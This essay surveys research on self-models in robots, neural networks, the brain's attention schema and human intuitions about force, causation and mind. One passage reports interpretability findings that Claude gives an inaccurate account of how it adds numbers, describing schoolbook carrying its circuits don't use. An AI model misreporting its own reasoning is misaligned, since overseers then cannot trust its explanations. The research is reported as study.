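Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that 90% of the improvement can be explained purely by the increase in complexity. That conclusion seems too strong, because the figure comes from ten samples and only six bodies. If each body counts as one data point, a standard 95% interval for R² runs from about 0.36 to 0.99. The bodies probably also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall over, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the number of joints.

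Percentages also exaggerate the benefit when the direct learner barely moves. If it covers 0.1 metres and the self-modelling robot covers 3.1, the improvement is 3,000%. If they cover 1 and 4 metres, the gain is still 3 metres but the improvement is only 300%. Complicated robots are harder to train directly, so the percentage could rise steeply with complexity even if the gain in metres didn't.

The comparison equalises data but leaves out the extra computation that self-modelling requires. It is still good evidence that a self-model can help a robot learn much more from a small amount of experience. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that this advantage may have contributed to the origin of self-awareness in humans, but their robots predict only the motion of their bodies, and six simulated machines provide little evidence about evolution.

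### Bodies that need little control

A well-designed body can reduce the need for control. The passive dynamic walker, for example, is a two-legged machine that walks down a slope using only gravity and the swing of its legs, with no motor or computer. Its decision loss is close to zero on a suitable slope, although it has no self-model.

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2014), in *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems*, ask how small a controller can be and still produce every behaviour that its body and surroundings allow. They define behaviour as what happens in the world, including the movement of the body, so two policies that send different commands but move the body in the same way produce the same behaviour. They group the body with the environment because the controller receives only sensor signals and can't directly detect where its body ends.

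Suppose a robot has ten sensors and four motors, each either on or off. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sensor patterns and 2⁴ = 16 commands. For each pattern, a policy needs 15 numbers to set the probabilities of the commands (the sixteenth follows, since they add up to 1). A controller that can represent every policy therefore needs

1,024 × 15 = 15,360 numbers.

But suppose the body and its surroundings allow only 20 of the patterns to occur, and the 16 commands produce only three different movements. The controller then has to set the probabilities of three movements in 20 situations, which takes

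20 × 2 = 40 numbers.

The other 15,320 numbers make no difference to what the robot does. The embodied behaviour dimension, Montúfar and colleagues' term for the number of independent ways behaviour can vary, is at most 40 here. An eleventh sensor would double the total of 15,360 numbers, but if its reading always matched another sensor's, the dimension would still be at most 40.

Montúfar and colleagues use this dimension to calculate how many internal units are enough for one type of neural network to generate all possible behaviours. Without the body's constraints, the number of parameters grows exponentially. In tests on a six-legged walking machine, they found that the controller could hardly have been smaller than the predicted size.

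This is perhaps the best case for omitting a self-model, because the controller can be tiny without performing any worse. But that holds only for one combination of body and surroundings. If a broken leg produces five new sensor patterns, a controller with settings for only the original 20 has no suitable response to them. The count also establishes how many settings are enough, but not how a robot could find the right ones.

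### Learning with a simple controller

Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, studied how simple controllers learn. Their simulated agents are small discs that drive around a racetrack and try not to touch its walls. Each agent has two sensors that detect walls at a distance, a third that detects contact, two wheels that turn fast or slowly, and a controller made of two one-bit units. An agent that hits a wall can only turn on the spot until both distance sensors are clear.

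The two parts of the controller send each other information in "complete" agents but are unconnected in "split" agents. Both kinds had to learn to predict their next sensor readings from their actions and the state of their controller while learning to drive. The success rate is the share of 20,000 steps that an agent spent free to move, averaged over thousands of runs.

| Agent | Average success rate |
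|---|---|
| Moves at random | 7.95% |
| Split, learns to predict | 8.01% |
| Complete, learns to predict | 15.21% |
| Split, with ready-made predictions | 33.69% |
| Complete, with ready-made predictions | 33.83% |

The split agents that had to learn to predict did hardly better than chance. Only about 2% of them passed Langer and Ay's success threshold of 16.8%, compared with a third of the complete agents. But when the experimenters supplied predictions based on an accurate record of the agent's experience, splitting the controller made almost no difference. The simple controller could drive the track about as well as the complete one, but it struggled to learn what its actions would do.

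This fits with cheap control, which concerns the controller a robot needs once it has the right settings. Langer and Ay also measured how much information the two parts of the controller exchanged. In successful complete agents, the exchange rose during the first 400 steps and then fell well below the level in unsuccessful agents. Their explanation is that an agent needs a complex controller while it learns how its body interacts with the track, and can then rely more on that interaction.

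The agents are extremely simple, and even the complete learners spent about 85% of their time stuck. Other learning algorithms might also cope better with a split controller. The few split agents that succeeded had predictors that combined information from the wheels and the controller in a more complex way than those of successful complete agents. They seem to have moved the complexity into their predictions rather than eliminated it.

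## The brain's simple model of itself

The robots that learned the shapes of their bodies did not model the computers that did the learning. The human brain also has a model of the body, which neuroscientists call the body schema, and people could hardly move without it. According to the attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues first proposed in 2011, the brain also models one part of its own computation, attention, which is the process by which it handles a few signals in depth and the others less fully.

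Graziano uses the theory to explain why people say they have an inner awareness and why they struggle to describe it as something physical.

### A robot looking at an apple

The argument starts from the engineering principle that a controller works better if it has a model of the thing it controls. The brain has to steer its attention, for example from a page to a noise in the garden, so a model of attention should help. The model should also be simple, because detail uses up processing that the brain needs for other things. It might cover where attention is now, how it tends to move and what attention makes possible. It would leave out neurons and their competing signals, since the brain can steer its attention without modeling them.

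In *Consciousness Engineered*, Graziano (2016) works out what follows by imagining a robot looking at an apple. The robot can search its internal models and describe what it finds. Graziano gives it one model at a time.

| What the robot models | What it can report | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| The apple | The apple is red and round | Whether it is aware of the apple |
| The apple and itself | Its height, its position, its past | What mental relation it has to the apple |
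| The apple, itself and its attention | Its mind has taken hold of the apple | What this hold physically consists of |

If someone presses the finished robot on the last point, it replies that its hold on the apple has no physical properties, so part of it must be non-physical. The robot is describing its attention, and it is right about what attention does. It sounds mystical only because its model leaves out how attention works.

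The theory doesn't require language. Graziano thinks a rat could have the same three models and use them to guide its behaviour, although it could never talk about them. *Illusionism Big and Small* therefore classes the theory as a higher-order theory of consciousness, in which one mental process represents another, but one that doesn't require explicit thought about thinking.

It isn't obvious why a missing detail would lead the robot to call its attention non-physical. Its model of the apple leaves out atoms, yet it never calls the apple non-physical. But that model includes the apple's size and shape, and the model of attention has nothing comparable. The robot would conclude that attention has no physical properties if it took its models to be complete, but if it knew they were simplified, it should say only that it doesn't know. The theory therefore depends on people trusting the model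 by default. Graziano accepts this and says that introspection will return the same answer every time.

Another complaint is that the theory explains why people claim to have experiences, but not why they have them. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, reply that whatever people believe about themselves must come from information in the brain, or they couldn't think or say it. This seems right about beliefs, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks an experience is more than a belief about having one.

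Graziano still avoids calling consciousness an illusion. The word suggests that nothing is there and that the brain has made a mistake, and it raises the question of who is experiencing the illusion. He prefers "caricature", because attention is real and the model of it is useful.

### Attention without awareness

People can attend to something without being aware of it. In experiments, a picture that people report not seeing can still draw their attention, so some researchers suggest that attention and awareness are independent. Graziano argues instead that in these cases the brain's model of its attention has become inaccurate. He compares this to an anaesthetised arm, which a person can still move to some degree, though it is less steady and easier to knock off course. If he is right, attention should be harder to control without awareness.

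Graziano and two colleagues tested this by flashing a cue on one side of a screen and then a target on the same side or the other. They measured attention to the cue by how much faster people responded when the target appeared on the same side. If responses took 400 milliseconds on the cued side and 430 on the other, attention to the cue would measure 30 milliseconds. In some trials the researchers masked the cue so that people were unaware of it. Attention to the cue fluctuated more over time in those trials than when people had seen it. Wilterson and Graziano cite further findings that people can't hold their attention on a stimulus they are unaware of, or suppress attention to it when it distracts them.

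These results fit the theory, but a mask strong enough to remove awareness may also weaken the signal from the cue, and a weak signal alone could make attention unsteady. Graziano acknowledges that most methods of removing awareness change the stimulus a good deal, which makes the two conditions hard to compare.

### The Active Self

Another account, based on predictive learning, leads to a similar view of awareness. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, constantly predicts what will happen next and keeps the models that predict well. It also has to predict some of its own activity, so it learns models of that too.

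The brain can think about only one thing at a time, and this is one regularity it can find in itself. Nobody can read an insurance policy and ponder the meaning of life at the same instant. The learned model represents this limit as a container called awareness, which can hold any thought but only one at a time. "An apple" and "an apple is on my mind" are therefore different thoughts, and only the second uses the self-model.

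The container is a fairly accurate summary, except over fractions of a second. Suppose someone takes 0.4 seconds to say "smile". For the first 0.15 seconds the listener's cortex can't identify the word, but by 0.3 seconds it has. The listener still remembers hearing the beginning of "smile" from the start. The brain made a series of guesses and then produced a tidier version of events, but the self-model contains only one stream of experience. This means the brain doesn't have to track two histories, and the difference between them almost never matters in ordinary life.

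The same kind of learning could also lead the cortex to model an inner decider. A rock soon becomes predictable to someone who handles it, and television static stays unpredictable but people lose interest in the specks. A live mouse stays both interesting and unpredictable, so the cortex models it as a source of surprises in its own right. People and animals also tend to reach predictable ends by unpredictable routes, and the cortex represents this pattern as wanting. For example, someone watching a friend drink coffee can't foresee each movement of the hand, but can foresee that the cup will reach the mouth.

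A person's own mind shows the same pattern. An appealing idea comes up, plans for it appear that the person couldn't have predicted, and the idea often comes true. The cortex explains this by modelling an Active Self, something inside the person that wants things and causes decisions. The Active Self resembles a subagent with the rest of the brain as its environment. People credit it with deliberate actions but not with reflexes. They treat a wish to finish their homework as the Active Self's own, and an urge to raid the fridge as pressure on it from outside, though the brain produces both.

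The account requires only that people can't predict the thoughts that lead to a choice, so it allows that they can often predict the choice itself. Someone who has ordered tea every day for ten years knows what they will order tomorrow, but few people could predict the thoughts that will pass through their mind on the way to the counter.

A more serious difficulty is the account's claim that the Active Self corresponds to nothing at all. The brain does compare plans, and deliberate actions presumably depend on that comparison more than reflexes do. The evidence for the claim is that people draw the boundary in quite different places. Some hear voices, some have several such selves, and practitioners of Haitian Vodou may treat advice from a spirit as an everyday event. That shows the boundary is partly learned, but it seems compatible with the Active Self being a crude model of planning, as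 the container is a crude model of limited processing.

### How the two accounts differ

Both accounts treat awareness as a simplified model of how the brain allocates its limited processing, and in both, the model leaves out the physical mechanisms that do the allocating. The accounts differ on why the brain has this model. In Graziano's account, it evolved to control attention, so losing it should make that control worse. In the predictive account, the cortex would learn the model because it improves prediction, even if it didn't help control attention.

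They also explain different things. Graziano's robot could report that its mind had taken hold of the apple without having any sense that it decides things. The Active Self is supposed to explain that sense. The predictive account explains the concept of awareness and leaves open whether this also explains experience. It rests largely on everyday examples, whereas researchers have tested Graziano's claim about control by building attention schemas into artificial networks.

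A model of attention may have uses besides control, such as predicting one's own behaviour. *The attention schema theory*, a paper mainly about the control argument, gives the example of a dieter who knows not to stand beside the dessert tray all night. The dieter makes this prediction from a rough idea of how attention works, with no knowledge of neurons.

### Removing the schema from an artificial agent

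Wilterson and Graziano trained a small neural network to catch a falling ball. The ball crosses a 10-by-10 grid in ten steps and changes direction at an unpredictable moment. Random noise covers the grid, except inside a movable 3-by-3 "spotlight" that represents attention. The agent gains half a point for each step the ball is inside the spotlight and loses half a point for each step it is outside. It then gains 2 points if its paddle catches the ball and loses 2 if it misses.

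The attention schema is a second grid that shows the position of the spotlight and contains no information about the ball. After 150,000 practice games, agents with this grid kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 steps out of ten (a tracking score of about 3.5 out of 5) and caught about 70% of the balls (a catching score of about 0.8). When the researchers blanked the grid after training, performance fell sharply. Agents trained without it from the start kept the ball in the spotlight for only about 5.4 steps out of ten (a tracking score of about 0.4).

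Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agents without the grid still had the information they needed, because the spotlight shows up as a clean patch in a noisy picture. The grid also gave a small network 100 more inputs to learn about, which could have hurt its performance. They concede that a larger network or more practice might have made up for the missing grid. The tracking loss of about 3 points is therefore specific to this network, and an agent with more capacity might lose much less.

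The grid is also an exact record of the spotlight's position, so the experiment doesn't test whether a caricature would work as well. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, came closer to testing this. They gave the agent a second grid with a black square that it could move independently of the spotlight. In their version, the highest scores were 4 for tracking and 2 for catching.

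| Agent | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Square tied to the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent learned to use the square as a rough guide to its own attention. A separate network could identify the spotlight's exact position 60% of the time from the main picture alone, and 81% of the time when it also had the square. The square didn't follow the spotlight exactly, but the agent did about as well as one with an exact copy, so a partial self-model led to almost no decision loss in this task.

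The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When noise turns every pixel outside the spotlight black, the spotlight is obvious and the agent hardly needs a model of it. This supports the idea that a self-model is worth having only where the agent can't easily get the same information from its surroundings. However, Piefke and colleagues had removed the memory that the earlier agents used, and some of the square's benefit may have come from serving as a kind of memory, since it stays where the agent puts it.

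### Networks that have to work together

A brain that models its own attention could apply the same model to other people. Graziano thinks this use of the model came later, and that it explains why a ventriloquist's puppet seems aware even to an audience that knows it isn't.

*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on teams of agents that had to escape from ghosts or clean a maze. The researchers arranged similar components in five ways, such as putting the internal model before attention, after it or alongside it. The agents did best when the model predicted attention and could switch parts of it off, but the researchers describe this advantage as marginal and their results as preliminary.

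*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) examined whether networks could recognise each other's attention. A "sender" network sorted pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, while the researchers recorded its attention. A "receiver" network then learned to tell real recordings from scrambled ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

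| Sender | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| With a schema | 80.87% | 70.61% |
| Without | 54.58% | 52.78% |

A schema in the receiver raised accuracy by about 6 points on average, and a schema in the sender raised it by about 22. The networks with schemas were no better at sorting pictures, or at switching from one set of pictures to another, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from extra complexity in general.

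Farrell and colleagues conclude that a schema makes a network's attention easier for others to interpret. The larger effect may have a simpler explanation. The networks with schemas also had a component that set some attention scores to zero, and the recordings included those zeros. A pattern with many zeros may be easier to tell from a scrambled version, whether or not the network that made it can predict itself. A control network with the same component but no self-prediction would help separate the two explanations.

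The researchers also had pairs of networks colour a picture together. On each turn both networks chose pixels without seeing the other's choice, and they shared the reward

reward = 0.5 × new pixels / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

Forty new pixels with no overlap score 20, but one overlapping pixel cuts that to about 7.4, so a network benefits from predicting its partner. Pairs with two schemas averaged 2.04, pairs with one averaged 1.91 and pairs with none averaged 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels, while its partner went on colouring few. Farrell and colleagues take this as a sign that the network with the schema had become the more predictable of the two.

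### Becoming easier to model

An agent can reduce the cost of a self-model by changing itself to suit the model. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify data and, at the same time, to predict the activity of some of their own internal units. Training tried to minimise

w_c × classification error + w_s × average of (predicted activity − actual activity)²

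where the weights w_c and w_s set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the second term by predicting its activity better, or by making the activity simpler to predict.

Suppose one version of a network has a classification error of 0.10 and a self-prediction error of 0.06, while a simpler version has errors of 0.12 and 0.01. If both weights are 1, the totals are 0.16 and 0.13, so training favours the simpler version even though it classifies slightly worse. If the self-prediction weight w_s is reduced to 0.1, the totals are 0.106 and 0.121, so training favours the first version.

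Premakumar and colleagues compared self-modelling networks with ordinary ones on three tasks, running each version ten times. They removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring complexity, so that the networks they compared had the same structure. They measured complexity by the spread of the connection strengths in the final layer and by an estimate of how many parameters the network was effectively using.

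| Task | Complexity with self-modelling | Accuracy with self-modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Lower | Almost unchanged in most networks |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Lower | No improvement |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | Lower | Slightly higher |

The exceptions were the smallest digit networks, with 64 or 128 internal units. When self-prediction had a weight of 20 or 50, these networks failed to learn the digits properly, and the second complexity measure gave meaningless values. A self-model uses capacity that the main task also needs, and a small network has less to spare.

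Baltieri and colleagues' coin-tossing controller was easy to model because it had only three memory states. Premakumar's networks start out more complicated and become simpler when they are trained to predict themselves. The study can't show whether self-prediction is special in this respect, because its control networks had no second task. Another extra task, or an ordinary penalty on complexity, might have simplified the networks just as much.

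### How a language model explains its addition

A system can also describe itself fluently without consulting a model of its own workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude, the company's language model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the rough size of the answer while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

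When asked how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude had to learn to do arithmetic by itself, but learned to explain it from explanations that people had written, which don't describe Claude's circuits.

The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examines one small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other language models also seem to add by methods not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm.

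Graziano's robot also gives a false account of its own workings, but that account comes from a simplified model of its attention, which changes as its attention moves. Claude's account of carrying the 1 seems to come from descriptions of how people add, and it would presumably be the same if Claude's circuits worked differently. The mistaken explanation doesn't affect the sum, because Claude gives it after the circuits have done the adding. It matters more to someone using it to predict where Claude will go wrong.

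Claude's explanations are sometimes accurate. When it worked through a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found an internal step that matched its written working. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation they found no trace of. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, so failing to find a step is weaker evidence than finding one that matches.

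## People reasoning about force, choice and mind

People use their own pushing, choosing and thinking to make sense of the rest of the world, so their simplified self-models may have wide effects, unlike Claude's account of its arithmetic. If so, the way they model themselves may make some parts of physics hard to understand. The most likely cases are force, causation and the physical basis of the mind, though each difficulty could also be explained without a self-model.

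### Balls that leave curved tubes

Newton's first law says that a moving object keeps moving in a straight line at a constant speed unless a force acts on it. In 1980 the psychologists McCloskey, Caramazza and Green showed students diagrams of curved tubes seen from above and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball goes straight, but many students drew a curve. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported what share of students drew each path.

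| Situation | Students who expected the ball to keep curving |
|---|---|
| Ball leaves a C-shaped tube | 33% |
| Ball leaves a spiral tube | 51% |
| String breaks on a whirling ball | 30% |

Some of the students said that the tube or string gives the ball a curving momentum, which gradually runs out. This resembles the medieval theory of impetus, which held that a mover gives an object an internal force that keeps it moving until the force fades.

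The impetus theory of motion is wrong, but it is simpler to use than Newton's. When someone shoves a box across a floor, it slides a short way and stops. Newton's explanation requires the strength of the shove, the box's mass and the friction with the floor, while the impetus explanation requires only one quantity, which the box gets from the shove and which then fades. Both imply that the box will stop and that a harder shove will send it further. The impetus theory fails on ice and for a ball in a spiral tube, though misjudging the ball rarely matters.

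### The feeling of pushing

White (2012), in *The impetus theory in judgments about object motion*, connects this simplified model of objects to the person pushing them. He argues that people rely on their extensive experience of acting on objects, not on a theory of impetus. That experience teaches them that a cause passes on its own properties to the thing it affects, as when a cup moves the way the hand moves. When people are unsure what an object will do, they apply this as a rule of thumb, so they expect an object that leaves a curved tube to keep curving.

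White has also proposed that people perceive force in a collision by drawing on what it feels like to push things. This could explain why Newton's third law, which says that two colliding objects push on each other equally hard, seems strange. When people watch an animation in which one square hits another and sets it moving, they credit the first square with more force than the second. Someone who pushes a door feels effort going out, and experiences the door's push on their hand only as resistance. Their self-model leaves out the equal force coming back. This does no harm to a person standing on a firm floor, but an astronaut who pushes a panel and ignores the returning force will drift away from it.

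Some evidence suggests that people's experience of acting affects how they understand motion. Babies usually become sensitive to cause and effect in such collisions at about six months, but Rakison and Krogh reported in 2012 that they can do so at four and a half months if what they see matches their own experience of acting. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that people think a thrown ball keeps accelerating after it leaves the hand. A belief in fading impetus can't explain this, since it implies that the ball starts to slow down as soon as the thrower lets go. Hecht and Bertamini suggest that people may project their intentions onto the ball, or feel that they still have some power over it while it's close.

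Children's answers are harder to reconcile with White's account. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the curved-tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. The youngest children did as well as the students, and school-aged children did worse. A four-year-old has already pushed thousands of objects, so if the error came directly from pushing, four-year-olds should make it too. White could reply that children need time to turn their experience into a general rule, but the rule would then need its own explanation.

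### Errors that depend on the question

The rival explanation is that the errors come from how researchers pose the problem. Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, showed 80 students a real spiral tube and asked them to draw the paths of a metal ball rolling out of it and of water flowing out of it. The physics is the same, but 53 students drew the correct, straight path for the water and only 31 drew it for the ball. Answering the water problem correctly just beforehand didn't significantly help with the ball.

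A second experiment, with 81 students, added a bullet fired from a rifle with a curved barrel. Of them, 51 were right about both the water and the bullet, and 39 were right about the ball. One student, who had taken two years of high-school physics and got As, said that bullets always go straight but that the ball would follow the tube around. Kaiser and colleagues propose that people first look for a similar event in memory, such as water leaving a garden hose, and turn to their general ideas about motion only if they find none, which is when the impetus error appears.

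People may judge a ball's path more accurately when they try to catch it than when they draw it. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* (Jennings and Davies, 2017) compared three groups of students. One group drew on paper the path of a ball rolling out of a spiral, another chose the path from six drawings beside a real spiral, and a third tried to catch the ball as it rolled out. The catchers were much more accurate than the people who drew. Jennings and Davies had predicted that the group choosing from drawings would score between the other two, but it didn't, so seeing the apparatus isn't enough to remove the error.

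A catch counted as correct if the hand was within an inch (2.5 centimetres) of the true path. The spiral was 44 centimetres across, so a ball that kept to the same curve would be only about 2.4 centimetres off the straight line after travelling 10 centimetres forward, and nearly 13 centimetres off after 20. The test is therefore demanding only if people reach for the ball some way from the tube. Jennings and Davies also describe an earlier experiment in which people had to push a puck through a C-shaped path. A quarter of them showed signs of the curved-path belief, even though they were using their hands. When physicists had to answer a spiral problem quickly, they fell back on curved paths, as non-physicists did.

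*Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* makes a similar but more general claim, that people's physical intuitions are inconsistent because they depend on the task. The same person may stack dishes skilfully but explain gravity badly.

For curved paths, the evidence seems to favour the rival, because a self-model that produced the error should produce it for water as well as for balls. The self-model explanation does better with people's judgement that the forces in a collision are unequal, which doesn't depend on finding a familiar example. To test it, one person in each pair could push weights by hand while the other watches the same weights make the same movements. Both would then judge the same animations. If the judgement of unequal forces comes from felt effort, changing what the pushers feel (for instance, with a glove that exaggerates the push coming back) should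 change their judgements but not the watchers'. If it comes from a general model of moving objects, both groups should respond in the same way.

### Causes as levers

The equations of classical mechanics work equally well in either direction of time. If a film of two billiard balls colliding is played backwards, the motion it shows still obeys them. Given these equations, the complete state of the world at noon fixes what happened at eleven just as firmly as what will happen at one. Yet people think they can affect what happens at one but not what happened at eleven.

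In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey traced this difference to deliberation. While someone is deciding whether to water a plant, they treat the decision as up to them, so they can't also treat it as evidence of what led to it. For them, the choice changes only what they should expect next. A neighbour, or the same person a week later, can treat the choice as evidence of what came before.

Suppose, for example, that physical laws run both forward and backward in time. Suppose also that some microscopic detail h in a person's brain at eleven o'clock determines whether they switch on a lamp at noon, and that the lamp then stays as they left it.

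| Detail h at 11:00 | Choice at 12:00 | Lamp at 13:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave it | Off |
| 1 | Switch it on | On |

Only two histories are possible. In both, the choice is tied to h as tightly as to the lamp, and an outsider who knew everything could work out either one from the choice. But the person has no record of h and no reason to care about it, so their model contains only the choice and the lamp. They treat the choice as a free variable, compare the two rows, and find that the lamp changes with it, so the choice seems to them to affect only the lamp.

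The future looks open for the same reason. The person's model includes both rows, and nothing in it rules out either. By MacKay's argument, even a forecast of the choice needn't settle for them what they will choose.

A person who leaves out h doesn't have to model their own brain, and loses nothing as long as h affects only the choice. If h also affected something else they cared about, the omission could do harm. The agents that played the prisoner's dilemma against their copies were in this position, because the same program produced both moves.

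In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), the philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that the basic laws relate whole states of the world to one another without marking any part as the cause. Causes appear when someone considers a part of the world and asks what would follow if its inputs varied. An agent deciding what to do has to consider its own action in this way.

### A machine that learns causes

In 1993 the philosophers Huw Price and Peter Menzies developed Ramsey's remark into a theory of causation, in which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Price has since argued that the direction of causation depends on the agent's perspective in time. A creature that remembered our future and made plans for our past would regard what we call effects as causes.

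This theory looks circular, because "bringing about" already means causing. Menzies and Price reply that people know from their own experience what it is to act, before they have any general idea of a cause. Their reply depends on the same experience of acting that White uses to explain force.

In *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (2023), Gerard Milburn and Sally Shrapnel try to define such an agent in physical terms, without relying on anybody's experience. Their causal agent is a machine that uses a supply of energy to stay far from thermal equilibrium (the state of even temperature in which nothing more happens). It has three kinds of parts.

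- Actuators change the world outside.
- Sensors change in response to the world.
- A learning machine adjusts its own internal settings until it can predict the sensor records from the actuator records.

Each adjustment gives off heat and can't simply be reversed, so the machine has a direction in time even if the laws governing its atoms don't. Milburn and Shrapnel argue that the relations the machine learns between its actions and its sensations just are causal relations. Machines with the same hardware in the same surroundings learn the same relations, but different hardware could lead to different ones. For example, a machine that can turn a dial but can't detect heat would never learn that the dial controls a heater.

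### Causes without agents

Many philosophers think this makes causation depend too much on agents. Moving tectonic plates caused earthquakes long before there was anyone to act, and nobody could have moved the plates. Menzies and Price answer that such cases resemble others that people can manipulate, as when a geologist presses two blocks together in a laboratory. But if this resemblance is what makes the plates' movement a cause, the plates and the blocks presumably share some physical feature, and it would be simpler to call that feature causation. James Woodward's theory keeps the idea that causes are things one could use to change their effects, but it allows any suitable outside influence to make the change, whether or not an agent is behind it.

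A rival explanation is that people see causes as coming before effects because the world itself is asymmetric in time. A stone that falls into a pond sends ripples outwards, but nobody sees ripples converge from the banks and throw a stone into the air. The universe apparently began in a very orderly state, and as a result the present contains many traces of the past and none of the future. On this view, a being that only watched the world would discover the asymmetry too.

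Observation alone can sometimes reveal which way causation runs. Suppose a lamp lights if either of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the nights, independently of the other. Over all nights, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help an observer predict the other. On nights when the lamp is lit, the second switch is on two times out of three, but it is always on if the first is off. If there are no hidden influences, this pattern fits a lamp that depends on the switches, but not switches that both depend on the lamp. If a single switch always matches its lamp, however, the records look the same whichever one depends on the other, and an observer has to flip the switch or unscrew the bulb to find out.

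One could build two of Milburn and Shrapnel's machines, one with working actuators and one that receives only a copy of the first machine's records, with the first machine's actions listed as ordinary events. If the second machine learns to tell causes from mere signs as well as the first does, agency isn't needed. If it succeeds with the two switches but fails with the single one, acting is a useful way to learn about causes but isn't what makes them causes. This second result seems most likely. It wouldn't undermine Ramsey's point about the open future, because only the machine that chooses has anything to treat as free.

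### The decider that nothing causes

To many people, free will means more than having an open future. They feel that a real choice begins with them, and that if anything physical caused it, it wouldn't be theirs. An agent can treat its action as a free variable without this belief, just as an engineer can vary a dial on a diagram without believing that nothing could turn it.

The Active Self, the inner source of surprises in the predictive account of the brain, could explain this feeling. A complicated clock can also surprise people, but they attribute that to not knowing how its wheels fit together. They see unpredictability as part of the Active Self's nature, so an underlying mechanism would contradict their model of it. So someone who accepts that cells deep in the brain make them hungry may feel insulted to hear that similar cells make them love justice.

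On this account, determinism is less threatening than it feels. If the laws of physics imply that a person will choose tea, the physical process leading to that choice includes the person weighing their preferences and settling on tea. The intuition that physical laws leave no room for choice may also be behind the argument that a computer program could never invent anything because it's "just math". But a brain is a mechanism too, and people can't see its workings either.

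A rival explanation is that people believe in an uncaused inner decider because they want to blame and praise one another. People who lose the sense of an inner decider, as some do after long meditation, could help distinguish between the two explanations. If that sense produces the belief, they should find it easier to accept that choices have physical causes, even if they blame and praise as much as anyone. Meditators might believe less in free will, but nobody seems to have surveyed them properly. A survey would also have to account for Buddhist teaching, which could produce the same beliefs without changing the self-model.

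### Bodies and souls

People also find it hard to think of their minds as physical. The psychologist Paul Bloom attributes this intuitive dualism to two ways of predicting things. With intuitive physics, people use mass and size to predict that a ball will roll downhill. With intuitive psychology, they use beliefs and desires to predict that a shopper who wants milk will walk towards the fridge. When they apply both to the same person, they think of that person as a body and a separate mind. This explanation doesn't require a self-model, because people could become dualists just by watching others.

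Bloom and two colleagues reported in 2004 that five-month-old babies expect a block to move along a continuous path but don't seem to expect this of a person. Older children separate mind from body more directly. *Mind-body dualism as social signalling* (Mazor, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bruce Hood and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children accepted that the copy would have the original's broken tooth and the marble in its belly, but they were much less willing to believe that it would have the original's memories.

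Iris Berent, who has developed Bloom's view, tested it with autistic people, who often find it harder to work out what others are thinking. In 2022 she and two colleagues reported that autistic participants were more likely than other participants to expect a replica of someone's body to have that person's psychological traits, and that they didn't share the tendency to see thoughts as surviving death. This supports a link between dualism and intuitive psychology, but it doesn't rule out a role for a self-model, since people may use the same mechanisms to understand themselves and others, as Graziano proposes for attention.

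Researchers disagree about how widespread dualism is. Edward Slingerland and Maciej Chudek found that early Chinese texts, which some scholars had described as free of dualism, often contrast the word for heart or mind with the body. In 2021 Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people in six populations, several of them outside the West, which abilities continue after death. People were more likely to say that knowledge and desires continue than that hunger does, as dualism predicts. But most participants usually answered that everything stops, and Barrett and colleagues concluded that everyone can think dualistically but the default is closer to materialism. Afterlife questions test only one part of dualism, however, since someone may think that the mind ends with the body and still feel that it's more than the body while it lasts.

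### Dualism as a signal

Mazor suggests that people believe in dualism because expressing it is useful. Bloom, Berent and Graziano make the usual assumption that people express dualism because they believe it, and that they believe it because it comes from mental models that are useful for something else. Mazor connects three intuitions to three parts of morality.

| Intuition | What it supports | Example |
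|---|---|---|
| Experience is more than brain activity | Deciding who deserves concern | People ask whether shrimps feel anything before deciding how to treat them |
| I could have been someone else | Fairness | Someone objects to battery cages by imagining life as a caged hen |
| I control my actions, beyond what my brain does | Responsibility | In 1973 an English court acquitted a nurse who had assaulted a patient while his blood sugar was very low |

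If dualists seem more caring, fair and responsible, people will prefer them as friends and partners, so everyone benefits from sounding like a dualist. People profess a belief most convincingly when they hold it, so they deceive themselves into holding it. Mazor compares the part of the mind that explains our actions to a press secretary, who does the job best without knowing the real reasons.

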